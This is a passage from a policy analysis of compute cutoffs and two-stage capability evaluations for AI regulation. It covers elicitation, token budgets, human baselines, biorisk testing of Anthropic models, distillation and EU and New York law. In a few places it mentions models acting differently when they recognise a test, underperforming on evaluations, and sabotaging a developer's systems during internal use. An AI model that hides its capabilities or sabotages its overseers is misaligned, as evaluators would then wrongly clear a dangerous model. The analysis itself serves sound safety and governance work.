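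Such an audit may well be worthwhile, but it could be most of the burden for the developer of a harmless model. Suppose it costs $8 million in the dollar example, where full obligations cost $10 million. This exceeds the $7.5 million limit, so the screening cutoff should no longer be the lower one. Even for the 29 largest models, the regulator would do better to impose the obligations directly, for a net benefit of $310 million, compared with about $239 million if it audited them first. If an audit cost as much as the obligations, no degree of accuracy could justify a lower screening cutoff, since J is never greater than 1.

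The limit is slightly looser when the evaluation is itself one of the obligations, as it is under the EU's AI Act. The developer of a model that fails does not have to pay for the same evaluation twice, so the condition becomes e < B × J / Sp2, or 79% of the cost of full obligations in the example.

A regulator can avoid the problem by separating a short test of dangerous capabilities from a full audit. Brundage and colleagues suggest a similar gradation, with four levels of assurance. They recommend the first level, which matches current best practice, for frontier AI in general, and the second as a near-term goal for the companies closest to the state of the art. The two highest levels are not yet feasible. Under a similar scheme, a model above 10^25 FLOP would get the short test, and its developer would face a company-wide audit only if the model failed the test or exceeded a second, much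 higher cutoff.

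## Carrying out the second-stage evaluation

Evaluators must take the same five steps in a short test as in a full audit. They choose which risks to test for, set the level of capability that counts as a positive result, get the model to perform as well as it can, compare its performance with people's, and decide. Mistakes at any step lower the evaluation's sensitivity (Se2), its specificity (Sp2) or both.

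In September 2026, Anthropic published a system card, a report on a model's abilities and risks, for Claude Mythos 5.1. The card describes all five steps of the evaluation for chemical and biological weapons risks. It illustrates the method, but Anthropic did most of the testing itself, so the testing was less independent than a regulator would want.

### Choosing the risks and the level that counts

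If evaluators don't test for a risk, they can't get a positive result for it, so Se2 for that risk is zero. The results don't show the omission, and people usually discover it only through an incident or somebody else's test. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the safety policies of twelve companies. Most got close to zero for commitments to look for previously unknown risks.

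Testing for a risk is also not enough if the results have no consequences. Anthropic tests its models for hacking, but Anterola and colleagues point out that the February 2026 version of its policy has no threshold for it. An earlier version postponed setting one, and the new version dropped hacking as a category.

Testing for more risks produces more false positives. If evaluators test for four risks and clear 95% of harmless models on each, they clear only about 81% on all four, assuming the errors are independent.

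Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use known weapons with catastrophic potential. It crosses CB-2 if it can replace the handful of world-leading specialists a well-funded team would need to develop new weapons of this kind. A threshold has to be low enough to catch dangerous models without holding back harmless ones.

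Both thresholds are written in words, but many of the tests produce scores, so someone has to decide which scores matter. On a virology test that includes images, experts average 0.22 and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58. On two long virology tasks, Anthropic regards anything above 0.80 as notable, and the model scored 0.81 and 0.87. In another test, the model has to design DNA that would get past the checks of companies that make DNA to order. Mythos 5.1 met all the criteria for one of ten pathogens, well short of the level of concern. But Anthropic suspects that the grading rejects some designs that would work and accepts some that wouldn't, and it plans to drop the test. After concluding that the model may have crossed CB-1, Anthropic applied the safeguards for that level.

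No score settles whether a model has crossed CB-2. If scores keep rising and nobody can say which score would change the verdict, that is a sign the threshold is poorly defined. In November, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with Anthropic in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that the next model, Mythos 5.2, had not crossed CB-2, but asked what kind of higher score would have shown that it had. European law doesn't provide a clear standard either. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that the EU's code of practice calls for "state of the art" methods without defining them, and that experts have not agreed on what they are. A regulator can at least set its pass marks before seeing any results. Stelling and colleagues would add a safety margin, because dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly.

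### Getting the model's best performance

Elicitation means getting a model to show what it can do. Evaluators choose the prompts, the tools, the number of attempts and how long the model may work. If they do this badly, a dangerous model gets a low score, and a more persistent user may later get it to perform much better.

A model trained to refuse dangerous requests may score badly on a weapons test only because it won't answer. Anthropic therefore used an earlier "helpful-only" version of Mythos 5.1, without the usual safeguards, for its red-teaming and CB-1 tests. Even this version occasionally refused or underperformed. Anthropic also suspects that some of the weaknesses the experts saw were worse in this version than in the finished model, which modestly lowers its confidence in the result.

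Another obstacle is that current models can work on a hard problem for a long time, but evaluators usually cap the number of tokens they may use. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a study led by the UK AI Security Institute, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of raising this cap. The table gives the average gain for six models released between May 2025 and March 2026.

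| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
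| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems, but the differences between tests are large, and evaluators can't know in advance which kind of test they have. On a set of hacking challenges, all ten models tested were still improving at the 50-million-token cap, so even those scores understate what the models could do. Newer models also tended to benefit more from large budgets, so an evaluation with a fixed budget may become less sensitive every year.

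The best warning sign is a score that is still rising when the budget runs out. A score that has leveled off is more reassuring, but different tools or prompts might still raise it.

A very tight cap on output length can make a test almost meaningless. In *How Output Format Confounds Data Quality and Capability in Instruction Tuning* (2026), researchers raised a small model's cap on school mathematics problems from 192 to 768 tokens. Its score rose from 19.5 to 78.0, because the lower cap had often cut it off before it reached an answer.

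Generous test conditions can instead make a model look more dangerous than it is. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit many answers and counted a problem as solved if any answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, the extra attempts added 25.2 points when the model was told whether each answer was correct, and 9.3 points when it wasn't. The relevant figure depends on the threat. A hacker can usually see at once whether an attack has worked, while someone trying to make a pathogen may need weeks of laboratory work to find out. A biology test that gives the model instant feedback could therefore overstate the danger.

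Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, and a larger budget doesn't correct for that.

### Comparing the model with people

A score is hard to interpret without knowing how people do on the same task. For CB-2, Anthropic used a test from the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics in which test-takers predict how well RNA sequences will function and design new ones. Dyno had already given the test to 57 people with strong skills in both machine learning and biology. Mythos 5.1 scored above the 75th percentile of this group on both parts, and Anthropic concluded that the model matches the top performers in the American labour market.

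Comparing a model with unskilled people produces false positives, and giving the people more resources than the model produces false negatives. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside critique, suggests that Anthropic's evaluation may have produced a false negative. The people could spend two to three hours on the task, while the model had two hours of tool use and a million tokens. The critique values the tokens at $50 and an expert's time at $150 to $250 an hour, and estimates that the people had two to ten times the model's resources. Anthropic also ran a version in which the model had 24 hours, two million tokens and eight reports from earlier attempts, and its results improved on every measure.

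For misuse, the more direct comparison is between people who have the model and people who don't. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that made this comparison. The 153 participants had little laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. In the summer of 2025, they spent up to eight weeks on laboratory tasks modelled on building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers gave 77 of them access to the internet and the leading AI models, without the models' usual safety filters, and gave the other 76 access only to the internet.

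Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The group with AI did better on some parts, such as growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3% of the others, though this difference was not quite statistically significant. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

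The trial was too small for a regulator to treat its main result as an all-clear. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, but so few people succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Used as a second-stage evaluation, it would have passed nearly two-thirds of the models that doubled novices' odds of success. Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as an estimate of the worst case. Four in ten participants with AI never uploaded an image for the model to analyse, so they may not have got the best out of it. The models tested are also now several generations old.

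The trial also suggests that an evaluation based only on biology benchmarks could make the opposite error, producing false positives for this kind of threat. The researchers had chosen models that did well on such benchmarks, yet the models' benefit in the laboratory was modest at best.

### Ruling a risk in and ruling it out

To rule a risk in, evaluators need a test that harmless models rarely pass. One sound demonstration is enough, even if the elicitation was poor. Ruling a risk out is harder, because evaluators need a test that dangerous models rarely fail and must make a serious effort to get the model to succeed.

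Anthropic calls its RNA test "necessary but insufficient". A model that failed it despite strong elicitation would probably be unable to design a new biological weapon, but a model that passes may still lack other necessary skills. Mythos 5.1 did well, so the test couldn't rule out CB-2, and the decision depended mainly on human experts.

These experts worked with the model on weapons scenarios and rated its help from 0 to 4, where 4 means the insight of a world-leading expert. The biologists' median rating was 2. Two of the three chemists found the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and the third gave it 0. Reviewers found that the model offered few original ideas, made overoptimistic plans and got some quantities wrong by a factor of ten. Other evidence suggested more danger. In an exercise on protecting crops from an engineered disease, graders couldn't reliably tell plans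 by general biologists using the model from plans by specialists using it. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 does not cross CB-2.

The outside critique agrees that this is probably right, but objects that the panel may have had fewer than ten experts and that no third party checked the biological and chemical findings. The number of experts matters because some are better than others at getting help from a model. If one expert in four could get world-class help from a dangerous model, a panel of three would include no such expert 42% of the time (0.75³), and a panel of ten about 6% of the time.

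Weak elicitation does the most damage when people treat a negative result as proof of safety. In the invented example with 400 models, 10 of the 29 flagged models (34%) were dangerous, as were about 10% of those the evaluators cleared. If poor elicitation reduces the evaluation's sensitivity from 80% to 30%, evaluators clear about 25 models, and 7 of those (28%) are dangerous. That is close to the 34% rate among all flagged models, so the regulator learns almost nothing from a negative result.

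The regulator's records would look better, however, because the evaluators found three dangerous models instead of eight. The seven they missed get the same clean result as the harmless models, and their developers may release them and drop precautions. No one can tell the missed models from the harmless ones until someone repeats the test with better elicitation or uses a missed model to do harm.

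False positives are much easier to notice than false negatives, because someone complains. Safety filters, which block individual requests, provide a comparison. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false positives. Evaluators are likely to face similar pressure from developers whose models they hold back, and very little from anyone harmed by a model they wrongly clear.

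A regulator can reduce this problem by allowing a third result, "not ruled out". Anthropic did something similar when it judged that Mythos 5.1 had not crossed CB-2 but still restricted its use in sensitive areas of biology more than it had for weaker models. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* proposes formal warning levels for such cases, so that companies don't have to improvise.

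### Between the flag and the result

Evaluators need a trained model, so the compute cutoff can flag a model months before the evaluation result is available. Anthropic narrows this gap by testing snapshots during training, and then bases its decision on both the final version and the trend. A positive result from an early snapshot is a useful warning, but a negative result is weak evidence about the finished model, which will probably be more capable.

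During this period, the regulator can rely only on the compute figure, so the precautions should suit any flagged model. The developer can protect the weights against theft, limit which employees may use the model, monitor what it does and keep it on isolated computers. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers several such measures, including a review before the company uses a model internally.

That review matters because developers often use models long before releasing them. Anthropic used Mythos 5.1 extensively in its own research before releasing it. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic's engineers also used the newer models during prerelease testing for software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible.

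An evaluation completed just before release is early enough to prevent public misuse of a model, but late for dangers that begin with internal use, such as a model that sabotages the company's systems or greatly speeds up the development of its successors. Brundage and colleagues point out that a model can cause harm even if the developer never releases it. For these risks, the regulator should require an evaluation before wide internal use.

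Internal use also produces evidence that a short test can't. Anthropic says its experience of working with Mythos 5.1 was the main reason it judged that the model couldn't replace Anthropic's researchers. This evidence has limits, since employees don't normally try to build weapons and the company has an interest in the verdict. METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, assessed the same question, but it had access for only 10 business days and relied mainly on information from Anthropic.

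More thorough evidence takes longer to gather. The work in the Hong trial lasted eight weeks, during which OpenAI and Anthropic each released a new model, and the results came out about six months later. A regulator could hardly delay every flagged model for a trial like this, but it could run one occasionally to find out how well its quicker tests predict what people can do with a model's help.

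### Is a flawed evaluation better than compute alone?

Supporters of a two-stage screen can answer most of these criticisms by noting that compute alone is a cruder measure. Even an evaluation that catches only 30% of dangerous models is informative if it wrongly fails just 5% of harmless ones, because the odds that a model is dangerous are then six times higher once it fails. If the alternative is to leave every model flagged by the compute cutoff unrestricted, using the evaluation is clearly better.

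The reply is less convincing if the alternative is to impose full obligations on every flagged model. With the invented dollar figures used earlier, imposing them on all 29 models above the higher cutoff has a net benefit of $310 million. Evaluating the models first, with a sensitivity of 30%, reduces that to about $122 million because the evaluation misses seven dangerous models. It would have to catch about 68% of the dangerous models to match the net benefit of using the compute cutoff alone.

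A weak evaluation is therefore safer if the regulator imposes more duties after a positive result but keeps existing precautions after a negative one. Developers would then have a reason to pay for better elicitation, since only a convincing negative result would free them from the precautions. To judge whether a negative result is convincing, the regulator would need to know what budget, tools and number of attempts the evaluators allowed, and whether scores were still rising when testing ended. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting performance across a range of budgets for this reason.

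## Identifying general-purpose models that a compute cutoff misses

A dangerous general-purpose model can end up below the compute cutoff, where evaluators never see it, in at least six ways. (Specialised models, such as those trained on biological data, raise separate problems.)

A compute cutoff misses some models because something other than training compute made them capable, so even a perfect count would be too low. It misses others because the law leaves out some of the operations a developer performed, or doesn't hold anyone responsible for them. Legislators can rewrite the counting rules to address the second kind of miss, but for the first they can only lower the cutoff or select models by some other property.

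### Better methods and better data

Developers keep finding better training methods and data, so a given capability takes less training compute every year. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Anson Ho estimated that this requirement falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% credible interval from twofold to fiftyfold.

Suppose the first model that can automate an attack on a well-defended target takes 10^26 FLOP to train. If the compute needed falls by a factor of r each year, then after t years a developer needs 10^26 / r^t FLOP. This reaches 10^25 when r^t = 10, so

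t = 1 / log10(r) years.

At Ho's best guess, r is 10 and t is one year. At the ends of the interval, t is 3.3 years or 7 months.

Other estimates vary widely, partly because they measure different things. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) draws on experiments with training methods and excludes gains from better data. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a study of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, which measured how quickly the pre-training compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance fell. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) reports a higher estimate for modern models. The highest figure is from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which tracks the least training compute that any model has used to reach each level of capability.

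| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Time from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, at 10^23 FLOP | 2.2-fold | 34 months |
| The study of 231 language models | 2.7-fold | 28 months |
| The estimate in *From AGI to ASI* | 6-fold | 15 months |
| Ho's best guess | 10-fold | 12 months |
| MIRI | 60-fold | 7 months |

MIRI's measure is the closest to what a regulator needs to know, because the dangerous model that takes the least compute to train is the first to fall below the cutoff. But the measure is fragile because it depends on fitting lines to a few models at a time. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) warns that careless use of a similar method could produce a rate of 5^12, or about 240 million-fold, a year.

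Comparing two models directly gives a lower estimate. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, took about as much training compute as GPT-3 did in 2020, but it scores far higher on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. Ho reports that the difference implies a two- to fivefold gain in efficiency each year.

A lower cutoff would catch these models, but only for a while. The EU's AI Act, with its cutoff of 10^25 FLOP, entered into force in August 2024. If the compute needed for the same capabilities fell tenfold each year, the EU would have needed a cutoff of about 5 × 10^22 FLOP by December 2026 to keep flagging them. That is below the 10^23 FLOP at which the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) start to treat a model as general-purpose. If the compute needed only halved each year, a cutoff of about 2 × 10^24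 FLOP would have been enough. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that if this trend reached the point where one consumer graphics chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model, governing AI through compute would probably be infeasible.

The Commission excludes the compute that a developer spends on exploratory research. Changing the rules to count it would hardly help, because a company that copies a published method did none of that research.

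### Distillation

In distillation, a small model (the student) learns from the outputs of a larger one (the teacher). The student imitates worked answers instead of learning the same skills from raw text, so it needs much less training. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the measured capabilities of its teacher, BERT, with 40% fewer parameters and about 3% of the training compute, according to Ho. At the same ratio, a teacher trained with 10^26 FLOP would produce a student trained with 3 × 10^24, well below even the EU's cutoff. But BERT was tiny by current standards, and the ratio may not hold for the capabilities that worry regulators.

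*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a more recent case, in which the Chinese company DeepSeek used its R1 reasoning model to prepare about 800,000 training examples and then fine-tuned six smaller Qwen and Llama models on them. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports DeepSeek's finding that the fine-tuned models outperformed small models the company had tried to train directly with reinforcement learning.

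The fine-tuning took very little compute. DeepSeek went through the examples two or three times, with a limit of 32,768 tokens each. Even if every example had been that long, the total would be 800,000 × 32,768 × 3, or 7.9 × 10^10 tokens. For the student with 32 billion parameters, the rule of thumb then gives

6 × (3.2 × 10^10) × (7.9 × 10^10) = 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP.

Nearly all of the student's training compute therefore went into the model that DeepSeek started from. If that model had been trained on 36 trillion tokens, the most for any of the Commission's small example models, its training compute would be 6.9 × 10^24 FLOP, and a 10^25 cutoff would still miss the student. A cutoff low enough to flag the student would also flag every ordinary model of the same size, because the compute figure doesn't show which models had a good teacher.

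### Reinforcement learning and other post-training

In 2024, Heim and Koessler left post-training out of their count of training compute, partly because it usually added little, at most about 14% for any large model that they knew of. But they cited research in which post-training enhancements improved models as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would have.

Suppose a developer pre-trains a model with 10^25 FLOP and uses another 1% for post-training. The total is 1.01 × 10^25 FLOP, but the model might perform like one trained with 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 FLOP. A compute cutoff can miss this model even if it counts post-training, because total training compute barely reflects the gain in performance.

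Developers have since moved much more compute into this stage. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that OpenAI concentrated on post-training a smaller model for GPT-5. It also reports that, on some benchmarks, reasoning models were as big an improvement as the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models.

When post-training is this large, the counting rule can determine whether a model passes the cutoff. A model with 7 × 10^25 FLOP of pre-training and 5 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning is below a 10^26 cutoff under the pre-training count that Heim and Koessler recommended. Its total is 1.2 × 10^26 under the EU's count and the one New York adopted in 2026. These wider counts still omit some compute. For example, the Commission lets developers leave out the compute used to train reward models, which grade a model's answers during reinforcement learning.

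Another option is to set a separate limit for post-training. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements, one of which would prohibit training above 10^24 FLOP in total and post-training above 10^23 FLOP. A separate limit covers someone who starts with another company's finished model. But it would have to be very low to catch DeepSeek's fine-tuning, which took at most 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP.

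### Computation spent on answering

Many models now work through a problem at length before they answer. This computation can make them much more capable, but it isn't part of their training compute. In experiments by McFadyen and colleagues, raising the token cap from 64,000 to 5 million increased scores on Humanity's Last Exam by an average of 11.9 points.

At two operations per parameter for each token, a model with 100 billion parameters needs about 10^18 FLOP to process 5 million tokens. An A100 chip running at its full rated speed performs that many operations in under an hour. A training run of 10^25 FLOP takes ten million times as many. A user who could never afford to train a model can therefore run it for far longer on a hard problem than anyone, including its developer, has tried. As chips get cheaper, more users can do this with the same model, although its training compute stays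 the same.

Counting users' computation toward the cutoff probably would not identify these models, because nobody knows before release how much computation users will use. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* notes that the total computation used to run a popular model can exceed its training compute by several orders of magnitude, but that total mostly reflects the model's popularity. The danger depends on how much computation one user can apply to one harmful task. A lower training-compute cutoff would help indirectly by sending more models to evaluators, who can then test them with large amounts of computation.

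### Fine-tuned, merged and compressed models

Anyone who has a model's weights can train it further, average its parameters with those of a similar model (merging), or store the parameters less precisely so that the model runs on smaller computers (quantisation). These changes take little or no training compute, and the new version starts with most of the original's capability. Whether a cutoff covers the new version depends on whose compute the law counts and whom it holds responsible.

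When a developer builds on existing weights, the Commission includes the compute used to produce them in the new model's total. If a developer merges two models trained on 6 × 10^24 FLOP each, the merged model's total is 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which exceeds the EU's cutoff even though the merging took almost no compute.

Under a separate rule, a company that modifies someone else's model normally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, the cutoff is a third of the relevant legal threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk.

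Few modifications use close to a third of the original model's training compute. The only exception Heim and Koessler knew of was a small robotics model, whose fine-tuning took about twice as much compute as its pre-training. DeepSeek's student models would not have qualified, even though fine-tuning improved them considerably. The Commission accepts that few modifications may currently meet the criterion and calls it primarily forward-looking.

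This can leave a gap even when the count exceeds the cutoff. Suppose a company takes another developer's 9 × 10^24 FLOP model and trains it for a further 2 × 10^24 FLOP, bringing the total to 1.1 × 10^25. If the original developer had done the extra training, it would have had to notify the Commission. The second company normally has no such duty because it added only 22% of the original compute, and the original developer isn't responsible for what another company did. The one-third figure is only indicative, and the Commission can also designate a model itself, but it would first have to find out about the model.

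The Commission has a reasonable argument for setting the limit relative to the original model's training compute. Training on a fixed amount of extra data takes more compute for a larger model, so an absolute limit would be stricter for anyone modifying large models. Some limit is necessary, because otherwise every small firm that adapts a big open model would have to notify. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have used an absolute limit, treating a covered model as a new one after more than 3 × 10^25 FLOP of fine-tuning. For an original model trained with 10^26 FLOP, the two limits are nearly equal. For one trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, a limit like California's would be ten times as high as the Commission's.

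Lowering the main cutoff would catch few of these models, because the one-third rule usually doesn't depend on it. Legislators would have to change the rule itself, for example by basing it on how much more a modified model can do than the original.

### Systems built from several models and tools

A finished product often combines a model with other components, such as a second model that checks its work, a search engine, and software that runs code. Heim and Koessler use "model" for the weights and source code and "system" for everything beyond them. A compute cutoff applies to the model, so it can miss a system with a dangerous capability that none of its models has alone.

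A simple addition can improve a model's results a lot without any additional training. When McFadyen and colleagues let models submit many answers on Humanity's Last Exam, telling them whether each answer was correct raised the gain by about 16 points. Few real checkers are as reliable as an answer key, but hackers can often tell that an attempt worked because they get into the target system.

Suppose a product combines three models trained on 8 × 10^24 FLOP each. Each is below the EU's cutoff, and the Commission adds their compute together only if the developer combines their weights. Legislators could require a total for the whole system, which here would be 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP. That total would still not account for a search engine or laboratory software in the system, and the rule would flag a harmless customer-service product that used several large models. A lower cutoff would flag the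 individual models, but evaluators would also need to test them with realistic tools.

### Which misses a legislator can fix

The table sorts the six classes by cause. The last column is for a scenario in which a regulator lowers the cutoff from 10^26 to 10^25 and leaves the counting rules unchanged.

| Class | Main cause of the miss | Would the lower cutoff catch these models? |
|---|---|---|
| Better methods and data | The quantity | Yes, for about a year at Ho's best guess |
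| Distillation | Both | Only large students |
| Post-training | The quantity, or the counting rule if it covers only pre-training | Many of them |
| Computation spent on answering | The quantity | Only if the model's training compute is above 10^25 |
| Fine-tuned, merged or compressed versions | The counting rule | Rarely, if the company making the changes has no duties |
| Systems of models and tools | Both | Only the larger models inside them |

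Distillation is the hardest case for a rule on counting training compute, because lawmakers have to decide whether a student model's total includes the compute used to train its teacher.

### Whether to count the teacher

When a developer trains a student model on data generated by a teacher model, the European Commission says the developer need not count the operations used to train the teacher. The developer does count the operations the teacher performed to generate private training data, including data later discarded. Suppose a teacher with 400 billion parameters, trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, generates 100 billion tokens for a student, which takes about 8 × 10^22 FLOP. The student has 30 billion parameters and trains on 10 trillion tokens in all, which takes 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Under the EU's rule, the student's count is about 1.9 × 10^24 FLOP. Including the teacher's training would raise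 the count to 2.02 × 10^26 FLOP, more than 100 times as high.

It is less clear what happens when a company distils its own model. Elsewhere, the Commission's guidelines treat anything a provider develops from a large pre-training run as the same model, and distillation is among the techniques that make it hard to say where one model ends and another begins. If the student counts as the same model as its teacher, the duties that already apply to the teacher might also cover the student. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

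The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, originally defined two kinds of frontier model. The first was a model trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million. The second was a model distilled from one of the first kind, if its own compute cost exceeded $5 million, so a distilled model could qualify without reaching 10^26 operations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 but objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", and she agreed on amendments with the legislature. She signed the amendments on March 27, 2026, and they take effect on January 1, 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

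The amendments brought the act closer to California's law. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) confirms that they removed both the distillation clause and the dollar threshold for models. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) keeps a cutoff of 10^26 operations, which includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. The act therefore counts post-training broadly but no longer takes into account the teacher model from which a model was distilled.

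At Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, $5 million pays for about 7 × 10^24 FLOP, so the old clause in effect set a second, much lower compute cutoff for students of frontier models. Suppose a company uses 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP to train a student from a teacher that took 2 × 10^26. The student would cost about $17 million and would be a frontier model under the original act but not under the amended one.

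The clause had serious weaknesses, however:

- It would have missed DeepSeek's students. Fine-tuning the 32-billion-parameter one cost about $10,000 at the same prices, and a student counted only if its teacher had itself exceeded 10^26 operations and $100 million.
- The act's duties applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million on compute for frontier models. The clause therefore mainly covered large companies' own students, not small firms copying a large company's model.
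- A student had to have capabilities "similar or equivalent" to its teacher's. Somebody would have had to evaluate the student to find out whether the law covered it, although the purpose of a cutoff is to decide which models to evaluate.

A legislature could restore the clause and fix the last problem by dropping the capability requirement but keeping a minimum amount of compute for the student. It would probably still not want to add all of the teacher's training compute to the student's count, because that would flag every small student of a large model, even the weak ones, and the teacher's compute is a poor measure of how much the student learned.

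Any such rule is also difficult to enforce. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) reviewed the EU, US and UK approaches and found that none had an independent technical way to check reported compute or to rule out evasion through distillation or fine-tuning. A data centre's usage records don't show whose outputs a customer trained on. The Commission also accepts estimates with a 30% margin, so a developer can honestly report 8 × 10^24 FLOP for a model that took 1.04 × 10^25.

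### Hooker's critique and the reply

Sara Hooker warned in 2024 that fixed cutoffs may soon be obsolete. Heim and Koessler agreed that rising efficiency weakens the link between a fixed cutoff and a level of risk, but expected this to happen gradually enough for regulators to adjust. They also argued that efficiency gains both reduce the compute needed for existing capabilities and help the companies with the most compute build more capable models, so the largest training runs should continue to produce the most capable models.

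Both sides can be right. Suppose that efficiency improves tenfold a year at every scale, and that the largest training runs grow fivefold a year, the recent rate according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The largest known run today used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. In a year, the largest would use 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP, equivalent to 2.5 × 10^28 with today's methods. A model trained just below a 10^26 cutoff would be equivalent to one trained with almost 10^27 FLOP today. The largest run would have gone from 5 times the cutoff to 25 times, but the unflagged model would be more capable than today's largest.

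Some research since 2024 supports Heim and Koessler. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* reports experiments in which the Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If other improvements also work better at larger scales, the biggest developers benefit most and small ones catch up more slowly than the headline rates suggest. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites an analysis of a 6,930-fold efficiency gain between 2012 and 2023, of which only a factor of about 2.6 was independent of scale. With the scale-independent gains alone, it would take about 26 years for the compute needed to match a 10^26 FLOP model to fall to 10^25.

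That figure is hard to reconcile with how quickly small models have improved. Ho notes that the researchers ran experiments of at most 10^18 FLOP, extrapolated the results to 10^23, and left out better data and post-training. These omissions matter because many developers have recently used better data and post-training to gain capability without larger training runs.

Other evidence favours Hooker. Ho observes that capabilities improved over the year to February 2026 without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data is the more likely explanation. GPT-5 used less training compute than the model before it, and Anthropic's disclosure about its 2026 models implies that a 10^26 cutoff now misses some frontier models. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) uses a theoretical model to argue that diminishing returns to scale will eventually let developers with small budgets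 come close to the frontier. If so, the largest training runs would still produce the best models, but their lead would be too small to matter for safety.

Which side is more convincing depends on the target condition. If a regulator wants to find the most capable models, Heim and Koessler's reply mostly holds, although ranking models by compute is less reliable than it was in 2024. If it wants to find every model that can automate a cyber attack, a rising frontier doesn't help, because an old model doesn't become harmless when a better one appears. In that case, Hooker's warning about obsolescence is correct, and a tenfold fall each year is faster than most legislatures can revise a law. New York rewrote its definition in March 2026 but left the cutoff at 10^26.

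The reply identifies one lasting use for a cutoff, even with a fixed target. If a dangerous capability first appears in a model from a very large training run, evaluators can discover it before smaller runs can produce it. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* suggests using this time to develop safety practices and defences. If the cutoff is 10^25 FLOP and the capability first appears in a model trained on 10^26 FLOP, the regulator would have about a year, at Ho's best guess, before a developer could reproduce it without being flagged. At the fast end of his interval, the regulator would have as little as seven months.

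## Identifying specialised models that a compute cutoff misses

Evaluators get that head start only if a dangerous capability first appears in a model above the cutoff. In biology, it may first appear far below it. Training the largest well-documented models of DNA or protein data took less than a quarter of 10^25 FLOP.

Cutoffs of 10^25 and 10^26 operations make sense only for general-purpose models, which have to learn several languages, programming and broad general knowledge. A specialised model spends all of its training on one kind of data. Evo 2, developed mainly at the Arc Institute, learned to predict the next letter in a DNA sequence, much as a language model predicts the next token. It can estimate whether a mutation is likely to be harmful, and it can write DNA that resembles the whole genome of a small bacterium.

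### How much compute biological models use

In *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, Brixi, Durrant and colleagues estimate the training compute of their own model and several others.

| Model | Training data | Training compute (FLOP) | Share of 10^25 | Share of 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evo 2, 40 billion parameters | DNA from all domains of life | 2.25 × 10^24 | 22% | 2% |
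| ESM3, 98 billion parameters | Proteins | 1.07 × 10^24 | 11% | 1% |
| xTrimoPGLM, 100 billion parameters | Proteins | 6 × 10^23 | 6% | 0.6% |
| Evo 1, 7 billion parameters | DNA, mainly from microbes | 1.26 × 10^22 | 0.1% | 0.01% |

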